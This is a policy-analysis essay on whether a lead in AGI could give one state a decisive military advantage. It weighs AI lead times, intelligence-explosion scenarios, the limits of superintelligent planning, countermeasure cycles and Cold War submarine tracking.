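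This is good evidence about the AI and drones of 2026 but weaker evidence about AGI. Iran showed that a much weaker state can hurt a stronger one with cheap weapons, but it did not show that it was the equal of the United States. Today's models spread easily because companies sell them to the public, but a government might block the sale of one that could design new weapons. A three-year gap would also matter more than it did in 1970 if AI made weapons research ten times faster.

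Scharre also thinks better chip controls and action against distillation could stretch a three-month American lead to 18 months. He calls this a small lead that would allow time for adoption. Zweibelson, by contrast, thought a lead of one or two years would probably be enough for dominance.

### Whether weaker AI is good enough

Some military tasks do not require the best AI. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were distilling models into small systems they could run on their own equipment. One unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by then several years old, to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work inside military networks. Researchers at a military university shrank an image-processing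 model to fit on a drone, where it could help with navigation and targeting even after the drone lost contact with its operators.

These examples show that old or small models can be useful to an army, but not that such models could hide a nuclear force from a much more capable opponent. Whether they could would depend on the particular contest and on how much better the opponent's AI was.

Pimpale argues that weaker AI would not be good enough, mainly because of cost. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. A state without this advantage could add silos and submarines, but each might cost it more than the leader would pay to defeat it. His example supports this less well than he suggests, because it assumes a hundredfold saving. AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, against a missile that costs $1 million. The tenfold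 saving he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

More importantly, Pimpale assumes that the rival's costs would stay the same, but they would fall if the rival had similar AI a few months later. The satellites and interceptors he describes would take years to build, so a rival three or six months behind would have most of that time to use the same cheap engineering for its own defence. His argument therefore requires a large and lasting gap in AI.

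### A gap in months and a gap in capability

Proponents argue persuasively that a lag of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, as in the faster of Aschenbrenner's two scenarios, even though it means little when AI improves slowly. Delaney writes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and that China would probably remain a great power if its AI were always nearly as good as America's.

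Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race to AGI, make a similar point using numbered levels of AI capability. An AI at level 30 might give a state a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. Being first to any level would then matter much less than being far ahead.

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given delay produces. Suppose both sides follow the same path, capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's AI is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lag, it is 4 times as capable if capability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

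| Capability doubles every | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | About 260,000 times |

These numbers are illustrative. There is no agreed unit of capability, and an AI that is 64 times as capable by some measure would not make an army 64 times as strong. The extra capability might matter a great deal in designing a weapon and hardly at all in a task that the weaker AI already does well. But the table shows that an intelligence explosion could widen the gap in capability even if the follower fell no further behind in months, which is why Scharre's 18 months might not be a small lead.

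An intelligence explosion might also lengthen the lag itself. Rivals need a stronger model's outputs to distill it, and a company whose best model was improving every week might use that model only for its own research. The past few years would then be a poor guide, because companies sold their best models to the world soon after training them. Rivals could still steal models, but they would have to keep doing so, since a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

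It is uncertain whether an intelligence explosion would go far enough to give one state a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that more efficient algorithms could produce still better ones and so open a substantial lead, but that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. They also argue that very rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. This is a good reason not to race, but a state that kept control might still dominate. In a later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage, but note that other analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

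### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 there was mixed evidence that AI progress had accelerated. On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. At the new rate, a follower six months behind would be missing as much progress as used to take three and a half years.

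This is the best evidence for acceleration, but it concerns one company and one measure. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable, but not in any fixed proportion. The figures also do not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. Some of it may have come from the company using more computing power or having better ideas.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

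Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two accounts may be compatible, because if research was getting harder, AI's help could have been substantial and still only kept progress steady. But the October report deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark was a general judgement.

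AI was therefore doing much of AI research by late 2026, and progress may have sped up sharply at OpenAI. This makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was a year earlier, but it does not show that one had begun or that American companies were pulling away from Chinese ones.

### What the critique establishes

If the lag stays at a few months and progress does not become much faster, the critique refutes the first premise for the United States and China. Neither would keep a lead long enough to design, build and field a new arsenal before the other could start responding. The exception would be a weapon that needed almost no building, such as a cyberattack. Fearon accepts that if only one side had AGI, and it could both disable the enemy's military networks and protect that side's own, it could greatly help conventional forces, "at least in the short run".

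Parity between these two countries would not automatically protect other nuclear powers. Delaney writes that Russia, unlike China, cannot compete in AI. Russia would need to use other countries' open-weight models, get help from China, or find that weaker AI was good enough to protect its weapons.

The parity version of the critique fails if progress becomes much faster or the leading state manages to keep its best models secret. A rival would then have to rely on weaker AI and on defences that need no AI. The short lags of recent years do not rule out a longer one, because companies were selling their best models and humans still directed most AI research.

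## What superior intelligence can and cannot do in war

The second premise of the case for decisive advantage is that a state with a large and exclusive lead in AI could turn better thinking into better fighting. Hardly any critics deny that AGI would help an army. They disagree with proponents about how much intelligence can achieve against opponents who hide, deceive and change their plans, and about whether anyone can set limits on a mind far more capable than their own.

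### The Calvinball objection

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He imagines an exchange about nuclear weapons. If an AGI might hack into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could disconnect the system from outside networks. If the AGI could then brainwash or extort the people who run the system, Fearon does not know what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would still be among the five worst problems. If the AGI could build a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon replies "That would really be something" to the final suggestion, that the AGI could detect all the smuggling too.

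With each answer, the proponent must assume a more powerful AI, until the argument depends on mind control or near-total surveillance. Fearon objects that if one may assume any ability consistent with the laws of physics, there are infinitely many threats and no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

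This is a good reason to ask proponents to name a capability and explain how it would work. But the exchange also takes some of the defender's preparation for granted, since each countermeasure works only if the rival has thought of it and put it in place before the attack.

Proponents can reply that nobody could list the weapons a far greater intelligence would invent, so the critics' failure to imagine them is no evidence that they are impossible. Aschenbrenner's appeal to entirely new science relies on this argument. A military staff in 1937 could hardly have planned against the atomic bomb, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until late 1938, but in 1945 two such bombs destroyed two cities. Even Weisiger grants that "almost by definition" one cannot predict exactly what a wonder weapon would look like.

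This reply supports the claim that AGI might bring decisive advantage, but not the claim that it would. Nobody can list the defences that AGI would invent either. The burden of proof depends on the decision. Even a small chance that AI will threaten the communications line to a government's nuclear forces can justify building a backup, because the backup is cheap and useful anyway. Attacking a rival's AI laboratories requires much better evidence, because a mistake could start a war. Fearon argues mainly against intensive arms racing and preemptive attacks. For decisions this dangerous, the burden of proof is on the proponents, and they do not meet it by pointing out that nobody can rule out the weapons they envisage.

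Lindsay makes the related complaint that stories about AGI contradict themselves and that anything follows from a contradiction. He cites a book chapter by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which predicts both that leaders will be unable to trust even their best intelligence reports and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. These predictions are compatible, since a deceived leader can send a very accurate missile to the wrong place. Lindsay is right that a theory predicting both order and chaos is hard to test, but a proponent with a specific weapon in mind can avoid this problem.

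### Limits on any intelligence

Fearon suggests some limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, though he admits they are not tight. He cites a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which discusses constraints from physics and computational complexity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a similar list in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. But they warn that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat.

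Physical law is the most certain of these limits, but it rules out very little. An AGI will not send messages faster than light, and it will need time and energy to build anything. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments that nobody can simulate accurately must run in real time, however fast the AI thinks. But most of the weapons that proponents describe are consistent with physics, including a better submarine detector, a cheaper interceptor and a swarm of a billion drones.

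A lack of information is a more serious obstacle. Fearon argues that an AGI could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, just as it could not predict next week's winning lottery number. Such outcomes depend on many small events that nobody observes, and the number of these events grows with the length of the forecast. A more intelligent system can infer more from the same data, but it cannot supply information that the data do not contain. The leading state could ease this limit by building more sensors, so the limit depends partly on hardware.

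Other problems are hard even with complete information, because the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to check them all. Geist believes tracking a rival's hidden nuclear forces is one of these problems.

In October 2026, AI settled two conjectures about the limits of computation. OpenAI's AI first proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this makes a whole range of optimisation problems hard to solve even approximately, if the answer has to be slightly better than a standard method already gives. Later that month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture behind many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly. AI confirmed one supposed limit and removed another within a few weeks, which is a reason to be wary of any military forecast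 that rests on an unproved conjecture.

The refutation of the ETH conjecture has had little practical effect so far. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the result does not provide a shortcut for every difficult problem. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

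The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that computational complexity theory gives no practical bounds on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. A commander needs a decent answer to one problem, not a method that solves every problem of the same type. Genewein and colleagues also note that approximate solutions often perform much better than the worst case would suggest. But in war the opponent helps to choose the problem. A defender who adds decoys is trying to turn an ordinary case into one of the worst cases, so the theory may matter more in war than in tasks such as planning a delivery route.

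Superior intelligence is also limited in operations that nobody can rehearse. A disarming strike on a nuclear power would happen only once, so an AI could not learn from repeated results as it could when running a national air traffic system. Suppose an operation has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must work. If each step has a 99.9% chance of working, the operation has about a 37% chance of success. If each has a 99.99% chance, the operation's chance rises to about 90%. Without realistic tests, the attacker could hardly know which estimate to believe. Fearon expects that AGI might improve military simulations, but that it would be very difficult to tell whether its forecasts were better or highly misleading.

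This mainly limits the attacker's confidence. The operation might work even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand, especially if the attacker had tested the parts separately and had spare weapons to make up for failures. Governments sometimes trust untested weapons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having test-exploded one, because its physicists were confident in the design. But an attacker whose disarming strike failed could lose its cities, a far greater loss than the United States risked from a dud.

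The last limit is the difficulty of coordinating many people. Once AI has solved a well-defined problem in biology, a new drug may follow quickly, but a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and withhold information. Fearon supports this with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule can combine individuals' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. The theorem is less relevant to an army than he suggests, because one of those conditions is that there is no dictator, and a commander can give orders. Subordinates may still hide bad news or resist change, which slows the adoption of new weapons. Replacing subordinates with robots would remove some of these difficulties, but as Fearon points out, it would also add hardware and software that can fail.

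### What a coin toss can protect

Randomisation is the only limit on superior intelligence that can be calculated exactly. Fearon argues that if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between lines of attack, an AGI cannot anticipate the choice, at least until the order goes out.

The same method works for a defender. Suppose a commander has to send a convoy along either a northern or a southern road and tosses a fair coin to decide. The attacker has enough troops to ambush only one road. If the attacker chooses the northern road with probability *q*, the chance of meeting the convoy is

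*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½.

The result is the same for any value of *q*, however the attacker chose it, so a superintelligence would meet the convoy exactly as often as someone guessing blindly. If ten convoys each chose between their own two roads by a separate coin toss, the chance of guessing all ten correctly would be less than one in a thousand.

The commander must use a real coin or something equally random, because people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns that an AI might learn. An attacker could in principle use the laws of physics to predict the toss, but would need precise measurements from inside the room. The drawback of randomising is that the convoy must sometimes take the worse road.

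But the attacker wants to destroy the convoy, and can do so more often without getting better at guessing the road. Suppose an ambush on the right road destroys the convoy 40% of the time.

| Attacker's position | Chance of destroying the convoy |
|---|---|
| One ambush | 20% |
| One ambush, planned by a superintelligence that studies the commander | 20% |
| One ambush, with weapons that succeed 90% of the time | 45% |
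| An ambush on each road | 40% |
| An ambush on each road, with the better weapons | 90% |
| One ambush, with sensors that find the convoy in time to move the troops | 40% |

AI might help with all of these improvements by making it cheaper to replace troops with drones, making weapons more reliable, or sharpening sensors. The defender could respond by using more roads. With *n* equally good roads and *k* ambushes, the chance of meeting the convoy is *k*/*n*, so the contest depends on the cost of adding roads and ambushes. Randomisation can therefore defeat an opponent whose only advantage is prediction, but it offers less protection against one that can also build and detect much more.

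### Genius against a competent opponent

Weisiger extends this reasoning to war in general, arguing that armies quickly learn to be unpredictable. They adopt what game theorists call mixed strategies, choosing among several options with certain probabilities so that no enemy plan is sure to win. Against such opponents, he writes, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, and its victories would still involve losses.

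Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their armour through the Ardennes forest while Allied forces moved into the Low Countries. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and diverted troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger concludes that an AGI might find the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail.

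The example also shows a weakness in his argument. The German plan worked because the Allied generals behaved predictably, as the Germans had hoped. An AGI might have foreseen this with more confidence than the German staff did, and might find similar openings that human planners miss. Mixed strategies protect only an army that uses them, and Weisiger accepts that historians are sometimes right to criticise generals for failing to adapt.

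A side can also lose many battles and still win the war. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent battles has about a 98% chance of winning most of them. Poker programs have beaten top professionals over thousands of hands, although they could not see their opponents' cards and lost many of the hands. A small advantage in skill accumulates when the contest is repeated and no single loss is fatal. A disarming nuclear strike is more like betting everything on one hand, so Weisiger's argument is much stronger against decisive advantage than against the idea that AGI would win conventional wars.

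Weisiger also argues that an AGI may have blind spots. Current AI is impressive at solving problems but sometimes fails unexpectedly at basic reasoning. If a military AGI did the same, motivated opponents could find and exploit its weaknesses, especially while it was new.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some support for this. In its simulated nuclear crises, language models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude played opposing sides. Opponents learned that GPT-5.2 tended to be restrained, and they escalated because they expected it not to respond aggressively. In one game GPT-5.2 correctly identified Claude's strategy but stayed restrained anyway. These were simulations, and much more capable models had appeared by the end of 2026, but the results show that a system can understand its opponent and still be easy to exploit.

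Developers can correct an AI's blind spot once they know about it. Blind spots are most dangerous when everyone relies on the same system. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking that would let people notice what the models miss. An opponent usually needs some experience of an AI to discover its weaknesses, and a surprise attack would give the victim none. However, the attacker would also have little warning of its own AI's mistakes.

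### Whether judgement can be automated

Lindsay argues more radically that judgement, by which he means goals, values, norms and the sense of what matters, is as much a human function now as it was in the Bronze Age. Military theorists often describe a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lindsay grants that sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data by prediction, but he argues that the whole cycle depends on judgement. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". He thinks language models still cannot make real commitments to a social world.

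This is also why he thinks AGI is so improbable. His near-zero estimate is for a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, a more demanding standard than the usual one. A system could fall short of it and still transform weapons research. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of systems one would have to model to build it. But AI may not need to reproduce human intelligence to outperform it, since chess programs beat every human player without modelling a human brain.

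AI's record in the year after Lindsay wrote is hard to reconcile with his account of what it can do. In November 2025 he called language models "bullshit machines" that produce plausible text without regard for truth. A year later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. It then proved that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. The security work matters in war because attackers can use such flaws to take control of computers.

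These achievements do not show whether an AI has good judgement. An AI can practise mathematics and programming and learn from clear results, such as whether a proof is right or a program runs. There is no similar test of whether an island is worth a war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models could explain the logic of deterrence, but across the 268 nuclear-level actions where what followed could be observed, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This might reflect poor judgement or the fact that nobody dies in a simulation. It is at least a reason not to assume that a model that reasons well also has good judgement.

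AGI could still bring a great military advantage even if Lindsay is right that only people can supply values. The leaders of the state that owned it could choose the goals and leave the planning to the machine. Lacey, who expects AGI to fight too fast for people to follow, thinks that a commander's statement of what an operation should achieve would become decisive (Small Wars Journal). Lindsay's argument would limit the advantage only if people had to make judgements at many points during the fighting, because the AI would then have to keep waiting for them. Lindsay believes that they will have to, and that automated warfare will depend on people more than ever.

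The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith is less willing to assume that judgement must remain human. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), he defines strategy as calculating how to use the available means for political ends, under uncertainty and against others who are doing the same. Nothing in this definition requires the strategist to be a person. He separates judgement from intelligence (the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information) and leaves open whether AI can only assist judgement or might eventually exercise it. He also sets aside whether machines really understand anything, because his concern is what they can do. This is a better starting point than Haugeland's remark, because a planning system could produce the winning plan without caring who won.

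Smith also argues that judgement becomes more important as machine intelligence becomes more abundant. If good AI spreads widely, many states will have excellent analysis, and it will no longer give any of them an advantage over the others.

People may hand over their judgement to AI without deciding to. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters follow events and make decisions, had reached full operational capability. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, erodes that intuition. A leader whose AI recommended a disarming strike would need it most, because there would be no earlier strike to check the advice against.

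## Countermeasures and the speed of adaptation

Suppose a state with much better AI than its rivals uses it to invent a formidable weapon. The third premise of the case for decisive advantage is that this state builds and fields the weapon before its rivals adapt. Critics reply that opponents in war always adapt, and military history mostly supports them. But some countermeasures arrived years late, and AI could make such delays more common.

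### The action-reaction cycle

A new weapon is usually most valuable when the enemy first faces it. Weisiger argues that any technology giving one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. The enemy tries to destroy it, hide from it, copy it, or fight in a way that makes it matter less. Its owner then improves it, and the enemy responds again.

In the Second World War, Allied aircraft used radar to find German submarines, which had to surface to run their diesel engines. Germany responded with the snorkel, a pipe that let a submarine take in air while just under water. Radar had much more trouble detecting a snorkel than a whole submarine. By 1950 the US Navy had a larger radar that recovered much of the lost range, but a submarine with a suitable receiver could detect the radar from at least one and a half times the distance at which the radar could detect the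 snorkel. The submarine could then dive before the aircraft arrived.

None of these improvements gave a lasting advantage, but a temporary one can be enough. The snorkel was a good countermeasure, but it came into wide use only in 1944, a year after the Allies had defeated the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic.

### Drones, jamming and nets in Ukraine

In Ukraine the cycle has been much faster. Both armies attack vehicles and soldiers with small drones that pilots steer by video from an onboard camera, and both learned to jam the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries a signal that jammers can't block, and Ukraine followed. Netting works against both types because it physically stops the drone.

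Ukraine began putting nets over roads near the front in April 2025 and had covered more than 2,200 km by mid-November 2026, according to UNN's *На прифронтових дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). It installed nearly 1,400 km of this in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures in BlackSeaNews' *В Україні антидроновим захистом облаштували понад 1300 кілометрів прифронтових доріг*. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* that in October Ukraine approved a strategy through 2028 that makes protecting such routes a national priority.

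Russia has done much the same. Axe (2026) reports in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor* that it fitted its vehicles with metal cages, then spines, and by November 2026 nylon nets. He writes that the nets may gain the vehicles only a few minutes and that the Ukrainians are willing to copy every attempt. Moscow authorities have been hanging nets around electrical substations because they expect winter attacks (UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Braces for Escalated Drone Strikes With Netting Around Moscow Power Substation*).

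All this supports Weisiger's claim that every innovation provokes a counter-innovation, and shows that a state can blunt an advanced weapon without advanced technology. But nets have not made drones useless, and putting up the 2,200 km of them took about 19 months. Ukraine could learn from each attack and survive to prepare for the next. A disarming nuclear strike, however, might be over within hours, so the victim would need countermeasures in place beforehand.

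### Attack and defence when both armies have AGI

Weisiger thinks even an AGI would suffer heavy losses breaking a well-prepared defence, because of modern firepower. Attackers struggle to break through without massing troops in one place, but doing so exposes those troops to destruction. The defenders spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapon, and give up ground to gain time. An attacker who takes one position has to expose more troops to take the next one behind it.

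Weisiger concedes that AGI could threaten this system. Drone swarms acting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences, and constant surveillance might leave nowhere to hide. But the other side would respond with countermeasures, and against an equal opponent no drone or sensor would survive for long. An army with AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. He therefore expects real but modest gains against an advanced army without AGI, and notes that much of the benefit of AI's speed would be available before AGI arrives. The largest gap would be between armies that have learned to use AI and those that have not.

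In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AGI on both sides would favour the defence. Better sensors and more accurate weapons could help an attacker pin defenders down, but he sees no reason why they should be better at this than at hitting attackers crossing open ground. He also expects AGI to bring more sophisticated mines that a defender could control. If each side's AI had broken into the other's networks, commanders could not tell whether a failure was an accident or sabotage, so they would be less confident about any complex operation and might be slower to start a war.

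Fearon's reasoning is plausible for an army that has to send soldiers forward, but weaker if the attackers are robots, whose destruction kills no one, or missiles, which do not have to cross the ground. He discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. In that case the defender's bases and ships are the exposed targets, so better targeting might help whoever fires first. He thinks the United States could make its conventional missiles much more secure by applying the principles that protect nuclear forces, but that having time to do so would help.

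### The relative-speed test

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy proposed comparing how long AI progress takes to become military advantage, in months or years, with how long the threatened states take to adapt. If the advantage comes first, a window of vulnerability opens. This could happen because AI advances extremely fast, or simply because a government is slow to respond.

The test can be written as a formula. Let *F* be the month in which the leading state fields a new capability, *S* the month in which its rival starts to respond, and *R* the number of months the response takes. The rival is ready in month *S* + *R*, so the window lasts

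*S* + *R* − *F* months.

If the result is zero or less, there is no window.

Suppose the leader builds a large sensor network and fields it in month 27. The rival notices the construction in month 9 and needs 18 months to respond. Its countermeasure is ready in month 27, just as the network starts working, so the rival is never vulnerable. Now suppose the new capability is software, which the leader fields in month 1. The rival doesn't notice it until month 12 and again needs 18 months to respond. Its countermeasure is ready in month 30, after it has been vulnerable for 29 months.

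The table adds some variations. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Leader fields capability | Rival starts to respond | Response takes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible construction | Month 27 | Month 9 | 18 months | None |
| Construction three times as fast, response no faster | Month 9 | Month 3 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Construction and response both three times as fast | Month 9 | Month 3 | 6 months | None |
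| Hidden software | Month 1 | Month 12 | 18 months | 29 months |
| Hidden software, response twice as fast | Month 1 | Month 12 | 9 months | 20 months |
| Hidden software, simple countermeasure | Month 1 | Month 12 | 3 months | 14 months |
| Hidden software, rival prepares early | Month 1 | Six months before month 0 | 18 months | 11 months |

Faster technological development does not create a period of vulnerability if both sides speed up equally and the rival can see what is coming. Hidden software is more dangerous. Even a rival that could respond instantly would be vulnerable for 11 months in this example, because it would not know that it had a problem. Getting warning a month earlier would shorten that period as much as engineering a response a month faster.

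Winter-Levy gives a realistic example of a hidden gain, in which the United States suddenly becomes much better at interpreting intelligence it already collects. Other states might not notice, because they would see no new satellites or ships. They would have much more warning if the United States were filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence.

The formula leaves out the leader's own uncertainty. Most countermeasures reduce the value of a capability without removing it, and a rival can hide them. Even if a leader's software seemed to show every enemy missile launcher, the enemy might have started building decoys the month before. The leader might therefore be wrong in either direction about whether the window was still open.

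### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The Cold War shows that a military advantage can last for years before the other side counters it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) shows that the US Navy often knew where Soviet missile submarines were, even though nuclear strategists commonly assumed that nobody could reliably find such submarines at sea.

Geography helped the Americans. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so to threaten the United States the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy had laid networks of underwater microphones, known as SOSUS, which exploited a layer of the ocean where sound travels far with little loss. The microphones could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away but gave only its rough location. Aircraft and quiet American submarines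 then searched the area, and an American submarine might follow a Soviet one for its whole patrol. At least three times in 1970 alone, an American submarine collided with the one it was following.

This tracking advantage was largely invisible, and the US Navy tried to keep it that way. Crews who followed up a SOSUS detection only listened, because sonar pulses might have revealed how much the microphones could hear. SOSUS detected its first Soviet nuclear submarine in 1962. In the late 1960s, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began to spy for the Soviet Union, which learned a great deal about American operations from him. In 1973 it started to deploy Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Soviet ships could protect the submarines there, and the water was too shallow for sound to carry as far. Soviet submarines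 did not become hard to hear until the end of the 1970s.

The window lasted 11 years if counted from 1962 to 1973, and it did not close completely even then. According to Long and Green, the US Navy towed long lines of microphones closer to Soviet waters and could still follow a Delta submarine if it detected the vessel leaving port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and "do a body count".

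The Soviet Union had strong reasons to protect its nuclear weapons promptly but needed more than a decade, so it is unsafe to assume that a nuclear power will always do so quickly. Some of the evidence is incomplete because the contribution of intercepted communications remains mostly secret, though the acoustic tracking is better documented. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, predicted that critics would object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have".

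But Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close enough for a splendid first strike. Long and Green take no position on whether a strike would have worked at any particular time. They note that during the 1960s the Soviet Union built more missile silos, hardened them, and learned to launch its missiles within minutes in a crisis. An attacker who could sink every submarine would still have faced those missiles. To disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would have needed all Soviet nuclear forces to be vulnerable at the same time.

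### Whether AI research would outpace the cycle

AI might open windows of military advantage more often than earlier technology did. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), three researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argue that defence planning has relied on countries building defences about as fast as scientific progress might defeat them. AI speeds up the science much more than the building. The first Columbia-class missile submarine, for example, will have taken from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

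They illustrate the faster scientific clock with three advances:

- In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match the AI system AlphaFold.
- An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have achieved this until 2045.
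- AI found nearly 400,000 new stable materials, while researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

These examples show that AI can compress decades of progress in some fields, but they are favourable cases because AI had plenty of data to learn from and only had to produce predictions, not working equipment. A military countermeasure or a new sensor has to work outside a computer, against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

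Generous and colleagues' argument about cost applies more widely. They estimate that a team of six experts might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising but unlikely idea for breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even ideas with very little chance of success would then be worth trying, if each was cheap to test. They list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles as one of the suitable problems. A navy can test such methods on its own submarines, but it may not know how a rival has recently changed its boats. A rival with similar AI could also search for countermeasures just as cheaply.

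If only the leader had such AI, the leader might open windows faster than its rival could close them. Suppose each new capability creates a 14-month window. If the leader fields one every three years, it has no open window for more than half the time. If it fields one every six months, two or three windows are open at any moment. Overlapping windows are more likely to expose submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same time, which a disarming strike requires. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that the Cold War pattern would continue.

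A rival would not have to protect every part of its force, because it could retaliate if a large enough part stayed safe. It also would not always have to replace a vulnerable weapon. The Soviet Union reduced the danger to its submarines by giving them longer-range missiles, years before it made them quiet. *R* in the formula should therefore be the time needed for the quickest adequate response, which may be much shorter than the time needed to build a new submarine.

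Generous and colleagues doubt that modifications could always save existing systems. They would prefer that the United States prepare many different ways of striking back, including some it developed but chose not to deploy. They think constant innovation would probably always let the country inflict unacceptable consequences on an aggressor, though they admit it might cause a destabilising arms race. Their paper makes a strong case for adapting faster, but it does not predict that nuclear deterrence would fail if states did so.

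Stefanick (2025) is more optimistic about submarines. He argues that technologies for finding an enemy's missile submarines can also protect one's own, and that protection will very likely improve faster than the threats. He expects the submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. This directly answers the relative-speed test, but it is most convincing if both sides have the new technologies. If AI compressed 20 years of research into two and only one side had it, the side hunting submarines might benefit first.

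### Simple countermeasures and early preparation

Threatened states can adapt faster by choosing simple countermeasures. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani mentioned nets over roads and dummy missile launchers, and Winter-Levy added that a state could drive its real launchers faster. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. A state can also adopt them without knowing exactly what its rival has invented, which makes them particularly useful against software that the rival keeps secret.

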